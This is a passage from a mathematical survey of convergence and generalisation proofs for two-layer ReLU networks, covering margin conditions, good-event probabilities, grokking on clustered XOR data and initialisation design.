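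For one hidden layer, the training loss can still reach zero if the noise stops at a suitable time and training continues with ordinary gradient flow. Tsipory and colleagues show that the weights at that time satisfy a convergence condition adapted from Song and colleagues, with probability close to 1 when the input dimension grows more slowly than $\sqrt n$. The condition therefore applies to partly trained weights instead of the initial weights.

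### How far the Jacobian moves, and where the method fails

The theorem allows the weights to move but does not prove that they do, so Tsipory and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer, with noise at $\beta=10n$, $50n$ and $100n$, and once without noise. They flattened the Jacobian into a vector and measured how far its direction turned from the start. With noise it turned substantially, which is inconsistent with lazy training. The training loss levelled off at values proportional to $1/\beta$, as the theorem predicts. The smallest eigenvalue of the feature matrix stayed away from zero in every run and depended mainly on which dataset they had drawn.

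A moving Jacobian does not by itself establish feature learning. Even if the labels played no part, the noise and the pull towards zero would eventually remove all dependence on the starting weights, and the Jacobian would turn then too. Tsipory and colleagues claim only a departure from the lazy regime and leave whether noise promotes feature learning to future work.

Their method fails under mean-field scaling, where networks do learn features at infinite width. This scaling shrinks the starting output by a factor $\kappa=1/\sqrt m$. The floor contains a term, omitted above because it is small at $\kappa=1$, of order

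$$\frac{n^2}{\beta^2\kappa^4}=\Big(\frac{nm}{\beta}\Big)^2 .$$

Keeping this term small requires $\beta$ to be at least $nm$, but controlling the bad event requires $m$ to be at least $\beta n$, and both can't hold at once. The term comes from the pull towards zero, which also ties the stationary distribution to the starting one. Tsipory and colleagues do not think this conflict is an accident, because their method preserves favourable properties of the initial network, whereas mean-field training is expected to succeed by creating new features that depend on the labels. A proof that allows arbitrary labels and does not track those features may be unsuited to mean-field training.

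### Averages over good and bad starts

A bound on an average can also hold when the bad event is not exponentially rare. *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks* (El Khoury, Vaiter and colleagues, 2026) studies *bilevel* problems, in which the objective of one regression depends on the solution of another. Its algorithm uses two regression estimates to compute each outer gradient, and the convergence theorem includes the average squared error of both. The estimates come from two-layer ReLU networks trained by gradient flow with early stopping.

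A high-probability bound says nothing about this average, because the error on the remaining starts could be arbitrarily large. El Khoury and colleagues remove the difficulty by changing the predictor. On a rare event, outside which the networks provably stay in the lazy regime, they set the output to zero. If the true regression function never exceeds $D$ in size, then a zero output has a squared error of at most $D^2$. So if the squared error is at most $\varepsilon$ on the good event,

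$$E\,[\text{squared error}]\ \le\ \varepsilon+D^2\,P(\text{bad event}).$$

With $D=1$, a failure probability of one in a thousand adds at most 0.001. A bound of order $1/n$ or $1/m$ on this probability is enough here, though far too weak for the change-of-measure argument. Truncation happens once and multiplies the probability by a constant, while the change of measure takes its $\beta$-th root. However, the guarantee covers only the truncated predictor. That predictor agrees with the trained network for almost every initialisation, but the trained network's own average error could be larger.

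Mosig García, Agazzi and Trevisan (2025), in *Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes*, bound an average without setting the output to zero. They compare the output of a trained two-layer network with that of its infinite-width limit, and show that the average squared difference, under the best pairing of the two random outputs, is of order $\log m/m$. The formula for the linearised network contains $(I-e^{-Ht})H^{-1}$, with $H$ taken at the start, and a bad start can make $H$ singular. They replace this expression with

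$$\int_0^te^{-Hs}\,ds,$$

which is the same matrix when $H$ is invertible and has norm at most $t$ in every case. In the linearised network, a start with a singular kernel then has an effect that grows at most in proportion to the training time. Their bound holds for training times up to a power of the width.

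## Classification: a margin present at the start

The regression theorems guarantee a perfect fit for any labels of bounded size, but they require widths that grow as a power of the sample size $n$. Classification is easier because the network's output only needs the correct sign at each training point, and real labels usually follow some pattern. Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error*, use both facts to prove that training succeeds with a width that grows only as a power of $\log n$.

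They keep the two-layer ReLU network and the random start of Du and colleagues. The labels are now $y_i=\pm1$, and training minimises the *logistic loss*

$$L(W)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ln\!\big(1+e^{-y_if(x_i)}\big).$$

This loss is small when every $y_if(x_i)$ is large and positive. It never reaches zero, so the theorem aims for a target $\varepsilon$.

### The margin condition

The condition says that some small movement of the starting neurons would push every output towards its label. Let $v$ be a function that assigns to each possible starting vector $w$ a direction of movement $v(w)$, of length at most 1. The *margin condition* requires a $v$ and a number $\gamma>0$ such that, for every training example,

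$$y_i\;E\big[\,v(w)\cdot x_i\;\mathbf 1\{w\cdot x_i>0\}\,\big]\ \ge\ \gamma,$$

where $w$ is a standard Gaussian vector. The expectation is the rate at which the output on $x_i$ changes in an infinitely wide network when each neuron moves along $v(w)$, or against it if its output weight is negative. A neuron is on for half of the starting vectors, so $\gamma$ is at most $1/2$. Nitanda, Chinot and Suzuki (2019), in *Gradient Descent can Learn Less Over-parameterized Two-layer Neural Networks on Classification Problems*, introduced the condition for smooth activations.

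Take the two inputs at 60 degrees again, with opposite labels. A third of the neurons are on for both inputs, and moving them along $x_1-x_2$ contributes $1/2$ to the first expectation. A sixth are on for $x_1$ alone, and moving them along $x_1$ contributes 1. The margin is therefore $\frac13\cdot\frac12+\frac16=\frac13$, which is the best possible. The same calculation for other cases gives:

| Angle between the inputs | $\lambda_0$ | Best margin, equal labels | Best margin, opposite labels |
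|---|---|---|---|
| 60 degrees | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| 1 degree | 0.0029 | 0.50 | 0.007 |

Near-copies always make $\lambda_0$ small, but they make the margin small only if their labels differ.

A positive $\lambda_0$ implies a positive margin. If each neuron moves by $\sum_jc_jx_j\mathbf 1\{w\cdot x_j>0\}$, where $c=(H^\infty)^{-1}y$, the expectations equal the labels, so the margin is 1. This movement has length at most $\sum_j|c_j|\le n/\lambda_0$, so scaling it down to length at most 1 leaves a margin of at least $\lambda_0/n$. The converse is false, since two identical inputs with the same label have $\lambda_0=0$ and a margin of $1/2$.

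### The good event

A finite network has only $m$ random neurons, so the proof has to show that they keep most of the margin. Let $U$ be the matrix whose rows are $u_r=a_rv(w_r(0))/\sqrt m$. It has Frobenius norm at most 1. If the weights move along $U$, the output on $x_i$ changes in the direction of its label at the rate

$$\frac1m\sum_{r=1}^m y_i\,v(w_r(0))\cdot x_i\,\mathbf 1\{w_r(0)\cdot x_i>0\}.$$

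This is an average of $m$ independent terms between $-1$ and 1, with mean at least $\gamma$. By Hoeffding's inequality it falls below $\gamma-s$ with probability at most $e^{-ms^2/2}$. A union bound over the $n$ examples then shows that all of them keep a margin of at least $\gamma-s$, with failure probability at most $\delta$, as soon as

$$m\ \ge\ \frac{2\ln(n/\delta)}{s^2}.$$

With $\gamma=0.1$ and $\delta=0.01$, keeping half of the margin takes about 9,200 neurons for 1,000 examples and about 14,700 for a million. Here the permitted error $s$ depends only on $\gamma$, whereas in the regression proof the permitted error per entry shrank as $1/n$ because the whole $n$-by-$n$ kernel had to be accurate.

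The complete event has three conditions, where $R$ is the furthest that any neuron will need to move:

- **Margin:** moving along $U$ raises every $y_if(x_i)$ at a rate of at least $\gamma-\gamma^2/8$.
- **Gates:** for each training input, at most a share $R+\gamma^2/16$ of the neurons start with $|w_r(0)\cdot x_i|\le R$.
- **Outputs:** every starting output has size at most $\sqrt{2\ln(4n/\delta)}$.

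Each condition fails with probability at most $\delta$. For the gates, Du and colleagues used Markov's inequality, but Ji and Telgarsky use Hoeffding's, so their bound depends on $\delta$ only through logarithms. For the outputs, they show that the vector of activations, divided by $\sqrt m$, has length at most 1 with high probability. The random signs $a_r$ then make a large output exponentially unlikely.

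### Why the smallest eigenvalue can be zero

Under gradient flow, example $i$ pulls on the weights with strength $y_iq_i/n$, where

$$q_i=\frac1{1+e^{y_if(x_i)}}$$

is always positive. However well the network already classifies the example, the pull is towards the label. With squared loss the pull is $y_i-u_i$, which changes sign when the output overshoots, so the errors can form any vector.

The vector of pulls under logistic loss always has the sign pattern of the labels, which is one of $2^n$ possible patterns. The tangent kernel only has to be positive on vectors with that pattern. The margin guarantees this, because $U$ has norm at most 1 and therefore

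$$\Big\|\sum_iq_iy_i\nabla f(x_i)\Big\|\ \ge\ \Big\langle\sum_iq_iy_i\nabla f(x_i),\,U\Big\rangle\ \ge\ \gamma'\sum_iq_i ,$$

where $\gamma'$ is the margin that the finite network keeps. The gradient can vanish only if every $q_i$ does, which means that the network classifies every example correctly with great confidence. Nitanda and colleagues point out that this restricted positivity is much weaker than a positive smallest eigenvalue.

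### From the event to a small training loss

The theorem uses a distance $D$, which measures how far the weights would have to move along $U$ to classify every example confidently:

$$D=\frac4\gamma\Big(\sqrt{2\ln(4n/\delta)}+\ln\frac4\varepsilon\Big),\qquad m\ \ge\ \frac{4096\,D^2}{\gamma^6}.$$

At such a width, and with any step size $\eta\le1$, the loss averaged over the first $\lceil 2D^2/(\eta\varepsilon)\rceil$ steps is at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-3\delta$. Since $D$ is of order $1/\gamma$, the width is of order $1/\gamma^8$, up to logarithms.

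The proof compares the trained weights $W_t$ with the fixed point $\overline W=W_0+D\,U$. A ReLU network satisfies $\langle\nabla f(x_i),W\rangle=f(x_i)$, with the gradient taken at $W$, and the logistic loss is convex in the output. Expanding the squared distance to $\overline W$ after one step gives

$$\eta\,L(W_t)\ \le\ \|W_t-\overline W\|_F^2-\|W_{t+1}-\overline W\|_F^2+2\eta\,L_t(\overline W),$$

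where $L_t(\overline W)$ is the loss of a linear classifier that has weights $\overline W$ and uses the network's gradients at step $t$ as its features. When we add this up over $T$ steps, the distances cancel in pairs, and the average loss is at most $D^2/(\eta T)$ plus twice the average of $L_t(\overline W)$. The number of steps makes the first part at most $\varepsilon/2$, so it remains to show that $L_t(\overline W)\le\varepsilon/4$.

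This bound follows from the good event. Moving a distance $D$ along $U$ adds at least $\frac34D\gamma$ to the margin on every example, even after some gates have flipped. The starting outputs reduce the margin by at most $\sqrt{2\ln(4n/\delta)}$, and flipped gates reduce it by at most another $\frac12D\gamma$ by changing the starting weights' contribution. With the chosen $D$, the remaining margin is at least $\ln(4/\varepsilon)$, so the logistic loss is at most $\varepsilon/4$.

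All this requires every neuron to stay within $R=4D/(\gamma\sqrt m)$ of its start. Let $Q_t$ be the average of the $q_i$ at step $t$. One step moves a neuron by at most $\eta Q_t/\sqrt m$ and moves the whole weight matrix along $U$ by at least $\frac34\gamma\eta Q_t$. The matrix stays within $\sqrt2D$ of $\overline W$, so it moves at most $(1+\sqrt2)D$ along $U$ in total. The sum of all the $\eta Q_t$ is therefore at most $4D/\gamma$, which keeps every neuron within $R$. A first-exit argument, as in the regression proof, removes the circularity of assuming this bound to prove it. The reasoning comes from Novikoff's 1962 analysis of the perceptron, an early linear classifier. Earlier proofs for logistic loss bounded the same sum less sharply and required widths that grew as a power of $1/\varepsilon$.

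The eighth power in the width requirement comes from limiting how many gates flip. A neuron whose gate flips has an input of size at most $R$, so if a share $s$ of the gates flips, the output changes by at most $s\sqrt m\,R=4Ds/\gamma$. This change must stay below $\frac12D\gamma$, so $s$ can be at most $\gamma^2/8$, compared with $\lambda_0/(8n^2)$ in the regression proof. Since $s$ is roughly $R$, $\sqrt m$ must be of order $D/\gamma^3$, or $1/\gamma^4$, which makes $m$ of order $1/\gamma^8$.

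For 1,000 examples with $\gamma=0.1$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.01$, the theorem requires about 800 trillion neurons and 39 million steps at $\eta=1$. This width is still impractical, but it grows by only 23% when the sample increases to a million examples with the same margin. The same increase would multiply the factor $n^6$ in the theorem of Du and colleagues by $10^{18}$.

### Test error

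If the margin condition holds for almost every example from the data distribution, the same argument also bounds the test error. No neuron leaves a ball of radius $R$ around its start, so training can reach only a limited set of functions. Ji and Telgarsky measure this set by its *Rademacher complexity*, which is how well its functions can match random signs on the training inputs. It is at most $R\sqrt{m/n}=4D/(\gamma\sqrt n)$, and the width cancels. With probability at least $1-4\delta$, the best network found during training misclassifies new examples with probability at most

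$$2\varepsilon+\frac{4D}{\gamma\sqrt n}+6\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The constants in this bound are large. With $\gamma=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=\delta=0.01$, the middle term falls below 1 only with more than about 450 million examples. Ji and Telgarsky also analyse stochastic gradient descent with a fresh example at each step, where about $1/(\gamma^2\varepsilon)$ examples are enough for a test error of $\varepsilon$, up to logarithmic factors.

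### How large the margin is

The theorem moves the dependence on $n$ into $\gamma$, so its value depends on how large the margin is for the data at hand.

| Inputs and labels | Margin | $1/\gamma^8$ |
|---|---|---|
| A linear classifier has margin $\gamma_0$ | at least $\gamma_0/2$ | at most $256/\gamma_0^8$ |
| Noisy XOR in $d$ dimensions | at least $1/(60d)$ | at most $(60d)^8$ |
| Random labels | at most $\sqrt{5/n}$, with probability 0.9 | at least $n^4/625$ |
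| Any labels, inputs at least $\theta$ from each other and from each other's negatives | at least $\theta/(100n^3)$ | at most $10^{16}n^{24}/\theta^8$ |

The smallest of the $n$ margins is at most their average. For random labels, this average is at most the length of a mean of $n$ terms with random signs, and the squared length has mean $1/(2n)$. Markov's inequality then gives the bound in the table. (Ji and Telgarsky state it as $1/\sqrt{20n}$, which has the right order but the wrong constant.) The required width is therefore at least of order $n^4$ for random labels, so the guarantee for arbitrary labels is no better than those for regression. The logarithmic width is available only for labels that the initial features already separate well.

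In the noisy XOR distribution, an input's first two coordinates are $(\pm1,0)$ for one class and $(0,\pm1)$ for the other. The remaining $d-2$ coordinates are random signs, and the whole input is scaled to length 1. No linear classifier can separate the classes. To construct $v$, Ji and Telgarsky find which of these four points is closest in direction to the neuron's first two coordinates. They move the neuron towards that point if it belongs to the positive class and away from it otherwise.

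For an input whose first two coordinates are proportional to $(1,0)$, neurons near $(1,0)$ push the output up and neurons near $(-1,0)$ push it down. The two groups would cancel, except that neurons near $(1,0)$ are active slightly more often. This difference in frequency and the size of each push are both of order $1/\sqrt d$, so the margin is of order $1/d$. For large $d$ the margin is about $0.23/d$, and using 0.23 as the constant instead of $1/60$ would lower the required width by a factor of about a billion.

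The distribution has $2^d$ points, so a training set can be exponentially large in $d$ while the required width remains a power of $d$. Reaching a fixed accuracy takes on the order of $d^2$ examples, up to logarithmic factors. This matches a lower bound by Wei and colleagues for every classifier that uses only the features of the infinite-width network at initialisation.

In this kind of proof, the required width must grow to some extent with $1/\gamma$. Suppose four XOR points in $d\ge20$ dimensions differ only in their first two coordinates. If the network has at most $\sqrt{d-2}/4$ neurons, its starting features fail to separate the points with probability at least one half. When this happens, the shared coordinates dominate every neuron's input, so each neuron is on for all four points or for none. The features are then linear in the input, and XOR is not linearly separable. For example,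 in 10,002 dimensions, the starting features of a 25-neuron network fail to separate the points at least half of the time.

Such a network might still learn the task if its neurons turn towards the class features during training. Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* that this can happen in a network with two hidden neurons, $f(x)=\sigma(wx+b)+\sigma(-wx+b)+g$, trained on the positive points $-1$ and $1$ and the negative point 0. If $b>|w|$, both neurons are on for all three points, so the output is constant and the starting features have no margin. From an explicit set of such starts, gradient descent with a suitable step size lowers $b$ until the neurons switch off at some of the points, and the loss then tends to zero. If $b\le-|w|$, both neurons are off for all three points, so the starting features again have no margin,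 but the loss stays at or above $\ln(27/4)$ throughout training.

### Later improvements

*Feature selection with gradient descent on two-layer networks in low-rotation regimes* (Telgarsky, 2022) reduces the required width from order $1/\gamma^8$ to $1/\gamma^2$, up to logarithms, for stochastic gradient descent on both layers. The proof still begins by showing that the random neurons keep half of the margin, which is now defined for the features of both layers. It avoids counting flipped gates, so the weights can move by order $\sqrt m$, comparable to the norm of the starting weights. With $\gamma=0.1$, a test error of about 1% takes around 26 million steps and 190 million neurons, with failure probability at most 7%.

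The starting margin also limits what this approach can prove. For labels that are the product of two input coordinates, Telgarsky gives a starting margin of at least $1/(50d)$, while a network with well-chosen neurons reaches at least $1/\sqrt{8d}$. The larger margin would reduce the number of examples needed from order $d^2$ to order $d$. Telgarsky proves that gradient flow achieves this in a simplified network whose neurons cannot rotate, but that network's width is exponential in $d$.

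Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization and Generalization of Gradient Descent for Shallow ReLU Networks*, keep the width requirement but improve the test error bound for two-layer networks from order $1/(\gamma^2\sqrt n)$ to $1/(\gamma^2n)$, the best possible rate up to logarithms. For each input, they separate the few neurons near their threshold from the rest, which respond linearly to small changes in the weights. On noisy XOR data, they show that $(240d)^2\ln(n/\delta)$ neurons are enough for the initial weights to have a margin of $1/(120d)$. Their training theorem still needs a width of order $d^8$, so here too most of the width is needed to control the gates.

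*Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to networks with $L$ layers. A width of order $L^{16}/\gamma^8$ gives a small training loss, and the bound on the test loss is of order $L^6/(\gamma^2n)$. However, the test bound requires a width that also grows as $n^3$, no longer just logarithmically in $n$. The paper also assumes that the random starting features have margin $\gamma$, whereas Ji and Telgarsky derive this from the infinite-width limit. In small experiments on noisy XOR data with two-layer networks of width 128, the test error was about $0.15\,d^2/n$, which agrees with the predicted scaling even though the width is far below what the theorem requires.

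Analyses of other architectures use the same condition. *Optimization, Generalization and Differential Privacy Bounds for Gradient Descent on Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) uses it for networks that learn their activation functions, with a width of order $\ln^6(n/\delta)/\gamma^6$. For attention layers, *On the Optimization and Generalization of Multi-head Attention* (2023) requires a good initialisation to have bounded weights, bounded outputs and a margin in the starting features. It proves that, for one model of the data, a single randomised gradient step from zero produces weights that meet all three conditions. It leaves open whether purely random attention weights also have a margin.

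## Clustered XOR data: the "good run"

Ji and Telgarsky's theorem applies when the random starting features already separate the classes. In *Benign Overfitting and Grokking in ReLU Networks for XOR Cluster Data*, training has to build the features. The first step of gradient descent is much larger than the starting weights, which is the opposite of lazy training. The starting weights still matter because they determine which gates are on during that step. Most of the conditions in the good event, called a *good run* in the paper, concern those gates.

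### The data and the result

Let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ be perpendicular vectors of the same length $\|\mu\|$. Each input is one of the four centres $\mu_1,-\mu_1,\mu_2,-\mu_2$, chosen with equal probability, plus standard Gaussian noise in $d$ dimensions. The clean label is $+1$ around $\pm\mu_1$ and $-1$ around $\pm\mu_2$, and each training label flips with a small probability $p$. A linear classifier without a constant term predicts opposite labels at opposite centres, so it is right only half the time.

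The network is again a two-layer ReLU network with fixed output weights, $a_r=\pm1/\sqrt m$. Full-batch gradient descent on the logistic loss trains the vectors $w_r$, whose coordinates start as Gaussians with standard deviation $\omega$. The theorem describes three things that happen with high probability:

- From step 1 to step $\sqrt n$, the network fits every training label, including the flipped ones.
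- After step 1, its error on new, clean examples is close to one half.
- From step $Cn^{0.01}$ to step $\sqrt n$, where $C$ is a large constant, that error is at most $e^{-cn^{2.01}}$ for some constant $c>0$.

This delay between fitting the training data and predicting well is called *grokking*. The final network also shows benign overfitting, since it still fits the flipped labels. Experiments with 100 independent runs show the same sequence, and a smaller step size delays both the fit and the later improvement.

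Leaving out constants, the theorem assumes

$$\|\mu\|^2\ge n^{0.51}\sqrt d,\qquad d\ge n^2\|\mu\|^2,\qquad m\ge n^{0.02},\qquad \eta\le\frac1{nd},\qquad \omega\le\frac{\eta\|\mu\|^2}{n\,m^{3/2}d}.$$

The required width hardly grows with the sample size, but the first two assumptions together require $d\ge n^{5.02}$, which is about ten billion dimensions for 100 examples. The noise vector is then at least $n$ times as long as a centre, so different inputs are almost perpendicular, with a cosine of order $1/n^2$ at most. But along a centre's direction the noise has standard deviation 1, much smaller than $\|\mu\|$, so the clusters are far apart.

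The last assumption makes the initial weights negligible compared with the first step, which moves a typical neuron by at least about $n^{5/2}m/3$ times its initial length.

### How random gates favour one cluster

Suppose there are 400 examples, 100 in each cluster, with no flipped labels. The inputs are almost perpendicular, so the gates of a random neuron behave almost like independent fair coins. (The proof shows that every on-off pattern has the same probability as under fair coin flips, up to a constant factor.) A neuron might be on for 54 of the examples around $\mu_1$ and 47 of those around $-\mu_1$, a lead of 7 for $\mu_1$. This lead is typical, because the difference between the two counts has standard deviation $\sqrt{200/4}\approx7.1$. For $n$ examples in equal clusters, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{n/8}$, so the lead is typically of order $\sqrt n$.

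The general definition allows for flipped labels. Let $S_r(\nu)$ be the number of clean examples around the centre $\nu$ for which neuron $r$ is on, minus the number of flipped ones. The lead is $D_r(\nu)=S_r(\nu)-S_r(-\nu)$. With $c_\nu$ clean and $b_\nu$ flipped examples around $\nu$, neuron $r$ is *aligned* with $\nu$ if at the start

$$D_r(\nu)>n^{1/2-\kappa}\quad\text{and}\quad \max\{S_r(\nu),S_r(-\nu)\}<\min\{c_\nu,c_{-\nu}\}-2(b_\nu+b_{-\nu})-\sqrt n ,$$

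where $\kappa$ is a small constant. The second inequality ensures that the neuron is off for a good part of both clusters. Being aligned in this sense is a property of the gates, and the starting vector itself still points in a random direction.

### The ten conditions

In the table, $\varepsilon$ is a constant below $1/4000$, and the conditions on clusters apply to each of the four centres $\nu$.

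| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| B1 | The noise in each input has an inner product of at most $10\sqrt{\log n}\,\lVert\mu\rVert$ with every centre, and the input's squared length is within $10\sqrt{d\log n}$ of $d+\lVert\mu\rVert^2$ |
| B2 | The inner product of two different inputs is within $10\sqrt{d\log n}$ of the inner product of their centres |
| B3 | Each cluster has $n/4$ examples, to within $\sqrt{\varepsilon n\log n}$, and its number of flipped labels is within $\sqrt{\varepsilon pn\log n}$ of a share $p$ |
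| B4 | Opposite clusters differ by at least $n^{1/2-\varepsilon}$ in size and by at least $p\,n^{1/2-\varepsilon}$ in flipped labels |
| C1 | The squared Frobenius norm of the starting weights is at most $\frac32\omega^2md$ |
| C2 | At least $m/3$ output weights are positive and at least $m/3$ are negative |
| D1 | Every training input switches on at least $m/7$ neurons of each sign |
| D2 | At least $m\,n^{-10\varepsilon}$ neurons of each sign are aligned with $\nu$ |
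| D3 | Among the neurons of each sign, all but a share $10n^{-20\varepsilon}$ are aligned with $\nu$ or $-\nu$, with $\kappa=20\varepsilon$ |
| D4 | Over the neurons of each sign that are aligned with $\nu$, the average of $c_\nu-b_\nu-S_r(-\nu)$ is at least $n/10$ |

The B conditions concern the data, the C conditions concern the weights, and the D conditions concern both. The proof fixes the data and the output signs, then bounds the probability that random $w_r$ violate a D condition. For D1 with 100 examples, Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound over the $2n$ counts require about 8,700 neurons to guarantee a failure probability of at most 1%.

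D2 must hold even for a centre that the data are biased against. If 107 examples lie around $\mu_1$ and 93 around $-\mu_1$, the average neuron has a lead of 7 for $\mu_1$, and only about 16% of neurons favour $-\mu_1$. B3 limits this bias to order $\sqrt{\varepsilon n\log n}$. A random neuron then overcomes the bias with probability at least of order $n^{-10\varepsilon}$, which gives the share in D2.

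### From gates to features

While the outputs are small, every example pulls on the weights with almost the same strength, $1/2$. One step then changes the input of neuron $r$ on example $x_k$ by approximately

$$\frac{\eta a_r}{2n}\Big[\,y_k\,d\;\mathbf 1\{w_r\cdot x_k>0\}+y_\nu\,D_r(\nu)\,\|\mu\|^2\Big],$$

where $\nu$ is the centre of $x_k$ and $y_\nu$ is its clean label. The first term is the example's own pull, which acts only if its gate is on. The second is the joint pull of the two opposite clusters, and it acts even if the gate is off. Since $d$ is at least $n^2\|\mu\|^2$, the example's own pull wins whenever it is present.

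This explains the perfect fit after one step. Take an example with training label $+1$. By D1, at least $m/7$ positive neurons are on for it, and its own pull raises the input of each one. Any negative neuron that is on for it switches off at the next step. The output is at least

$$\frac{\eta d}{28n}-\eta\|\mu\|^2>0 .$$

The calculation uses the training label, whether or not it is clean, so the network fits flipped labels just as quickly.

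The same step teaches the network almost nothing about the clusters. Positive and negative output weights are equally likely, so in a wide network the ReLU contributions average to half of their linear parts. The output after one step is close to

$$\frac{\eta}{8n}\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,x_i\cdot x .$$

This linear classifier fits the training set because each $x_k$ has a much larger inner product with itself than with all the others combined. On new data it gives opposite clusters opposite labels, so it is right about half the time.

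From the second step on, the lead depends on which gates the first step switched on. Consider a positive neuron that starts with the counts 54 and 47. Around $\mu_1$, the 54 active clean examples keep their gates on by their own pull, and the joint pull switches on the other 46. Around $-\mu_1$, the 47 active examples also stay on, but the joint pull keeps the other 53 off. The lead therefore jumps from 7 to $100-47=53$ in one step and stays there, so every further step moves the neuron along $\mu_1$ by about the same amount. D4 guarantees that these later leads are of order $n$ on average.

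A negative neuron with the same initial counts behaves differently. The examples around $\pm\mu_1$ have the clean label $+1$, so each one pushes the neuron away as soon as its gate is on. The counts go from 54 and 47 to 0 and 53, and then to 46 and 0. The leads are 7, $-53$ and 46, which add up to zero. The second inequality in the definition of an aligned neuron makes these reversals large enough for the proof. Over $t$ steps, the absolute value of the sum of the leads stays below about $n+t\sqrt n$, up to a logarithmic factor, whereas for the positive neuron the sum grows as $nt$.

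So positive neurons learn $\pm\mu_1$ while negative neurons learn almost nothing about that direction, and the reverse holds for $\pm\mu_2$. A new example from the cluster around $\mu_1$ gets the right label once the growing response of the positive neurons exceeds the roughly constant response of the negative ones. The share of neurons aligned with $\mu_1$ may be only $n^{-10\varepsilon}$, so the proof allows $Cn^{10\varepsilon}$ steps for this to happen. After that, the average output on the cluster is large compared with the norm of the weights, and Gaussian concentration gives the small test error.

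The theorem stops at step $\sqrt n$ because the proof relies on the examples continuing to contribute almost equally to the gradient. Otherwise, the examples with flipped labels could gain too much influence. The behaviour after step $\sqrt n$ is an open question.

### Why the event needs imbalance

Anti-concentration, which keeps most gates from starting too close to zero in the regression proofs, here keeps the numbers of clean examples that activate a neuron from being too equal around opposite centres. If no labels were flipped and a neuron were on for exactly as many examples around $\mu_1$ as around $-\mu_1$, their joint pull would be zero and the neuron's first step would favour neither centre. The proof therefore needs a lower bound on the difference between these counts, as well as upper bounds on the irregularities of the random draw.

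The lower bounds come from the *Berry–Esseen theorem*, by which the distribution of a centred and rescaled sum of $n$ independent terms differs from a Gaussian by at most order $1/\sqrt n$. A Gaussian rarely lands in a short interval around zero, so the chance that a neuron's lead is below $n^{1/2-20\varepsilon}$ in size is at most of order $n^{-20\varepsilon}$, which gives D3.

B4 applies the same idea to the data, for a different purpose. After one step, a network of finite width computes the linear function above plus an error from the random output signs. On the cluster around $\mu_1$, the linear part is proportional to the imbalance between the two opposite clusters, which is usually of order $\sqrt n$. This error is of order $\sqrt{n/m}$, up to logarithms. If the imbalance were very small, the error could determine the predicted labels, and the test error might not be near one half.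 The proofs of the perfect fit and of the later generalisation do not use B4.

### The probability of a good run

A good run has probability at least $1-O(n^{-\varepsilon})$. The theorem subtracts a further $O(1/\sqrt m)$, which comes from the near-chance result after one step, where the proof applies the Berry–Esseen theorem to a sum over the $m$ neurons, rather than from the ten conditions. The perfect fit and the later generalisation hold in every good run, so the extra term doesn't affect them. It is the smaller of the two terms, since the assumption $m\ge n^{0.02}$ makes it at most order $n^{-0.01}$.

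Both bounds describe only the limit of very large samples. Because $\varepsilon$ is below $1/4000$, bringing $n^{-\varepsilon}$ down to 0.01 would take more than $10^{8000}$ examples. At any practical sample size, the threshold $n^{1/2-\varepsilon}$ is almost exactly $\sqrt n$, while the difference in size between two opposite clusters has a standard deviation of $0.71\sqrt n$. A given pair therefore meets the size condition in B4 in about 16% of draws, so most practical runs are not good runs as defined. With a threshold of $0.01\sqrt n$ the figure would be about 99%, so the mechanism can be common in practice even though the formal event is rare.

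### Earlier good runs

The list extends earlier ones for data with two clusters of opposite label. B1, B2 and C1 are essentially conditions of Frei and colleagues, and D1 resembles one that Xu and Gu added for activations such as the ReLU. In those data a single direction separates the classes, so neurons don't have to align with one of two opposite centres that share a label. The requirements on imbalance and aligned neurons are new in the XOR proof. There was also no delay between overfitting and good predictions in the earlier proofs.

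The length of the centres matters too. Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett earlier studied XOR clusters with longer centres and flipped labels. In that setting, a network trained with early stopping predicts clean labels almost perfectly while its training error is still close to the share of flipped labels.

### Regression with noisy labels

Park and colleagues use a shared event for regression with inputs uniform on a sphere, bounded labels and lazy training. They follow two gradient flows from the same starting weights, one on the training loss and one on the expected loss over the data distribution. One theorem bounds the distance from the second flow to the true regression function, another bounds the distance between the flows, and a third bounds the training error. The theorems use different parts of one list of assumptions but hold on the same event, so their conclusions can be combined.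 For this reason, Park and colleagues proved convergence again even though convergence theorems already existed.

The third theorem, however, cannot hold as stated. It bounds the mean squared training error at time $t$ by $e^{-t/(4d)}$. Suppose the labels are independent random signs, which the assumptions allow. The error starts at 1 and initially falls at the rate

$$\frac4{n^2}\,y^\top H(0)\,y .$$

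Averaged over the labels, this is $4/n^2$ times the trace of $H(0)$. The trace is about $n/2$, so the average rate is about $2/n$. The theorem requires a rate of at least $1/(4d)$, which by Markov's inequality happens with probability at most about $8d/n$. But one of the assumptions requires $n$ to be at least $90d$, even if its unspecified constant is only 1. The objection does not affect the first theorem, which involves no training sample.

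### Designing the start for a fixed dimension

Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2025), in *Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization*, prove a general form of this limitation. With a fixed kernel, gradient flow needs an expected training time of at least order $n$ to fit a fixed fraction of the noise. Known results show that, in a fixed dimension, several common kernels predict badly if they fit noisy labels exactly. The paper avoids this problem by using an initialisation distribution that changes with the sample size.

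A small share of the neurons, the *global* ones, start with Gaussian weights. Each of the others is *local*: it is on only in a tiny cap around a random point of the sphere. The cap's radius is

$$\rho=\frac14\Big(\frac{\delta}{3n^2}\Big)^{1/(d-1)} .$$

With probability at least $1-\delta/6$, all training inputs are more than $4\rho$ apart, so no local neuron is on for two of them. On the training inputs, the limiting kernel is then proportional to

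$$G+sI,$$

where $G$ is the kernel matrix of the global neurons and $s>0$ is a constant that the designer chooses. The local neurons supply the term $sI$, which keeps the smallest eigenvalue away from zero. In the regression proofs that eigenvalue depended on the geometry of the data, but here the starting distribution guarantees a known lower bound for any separated inputs.

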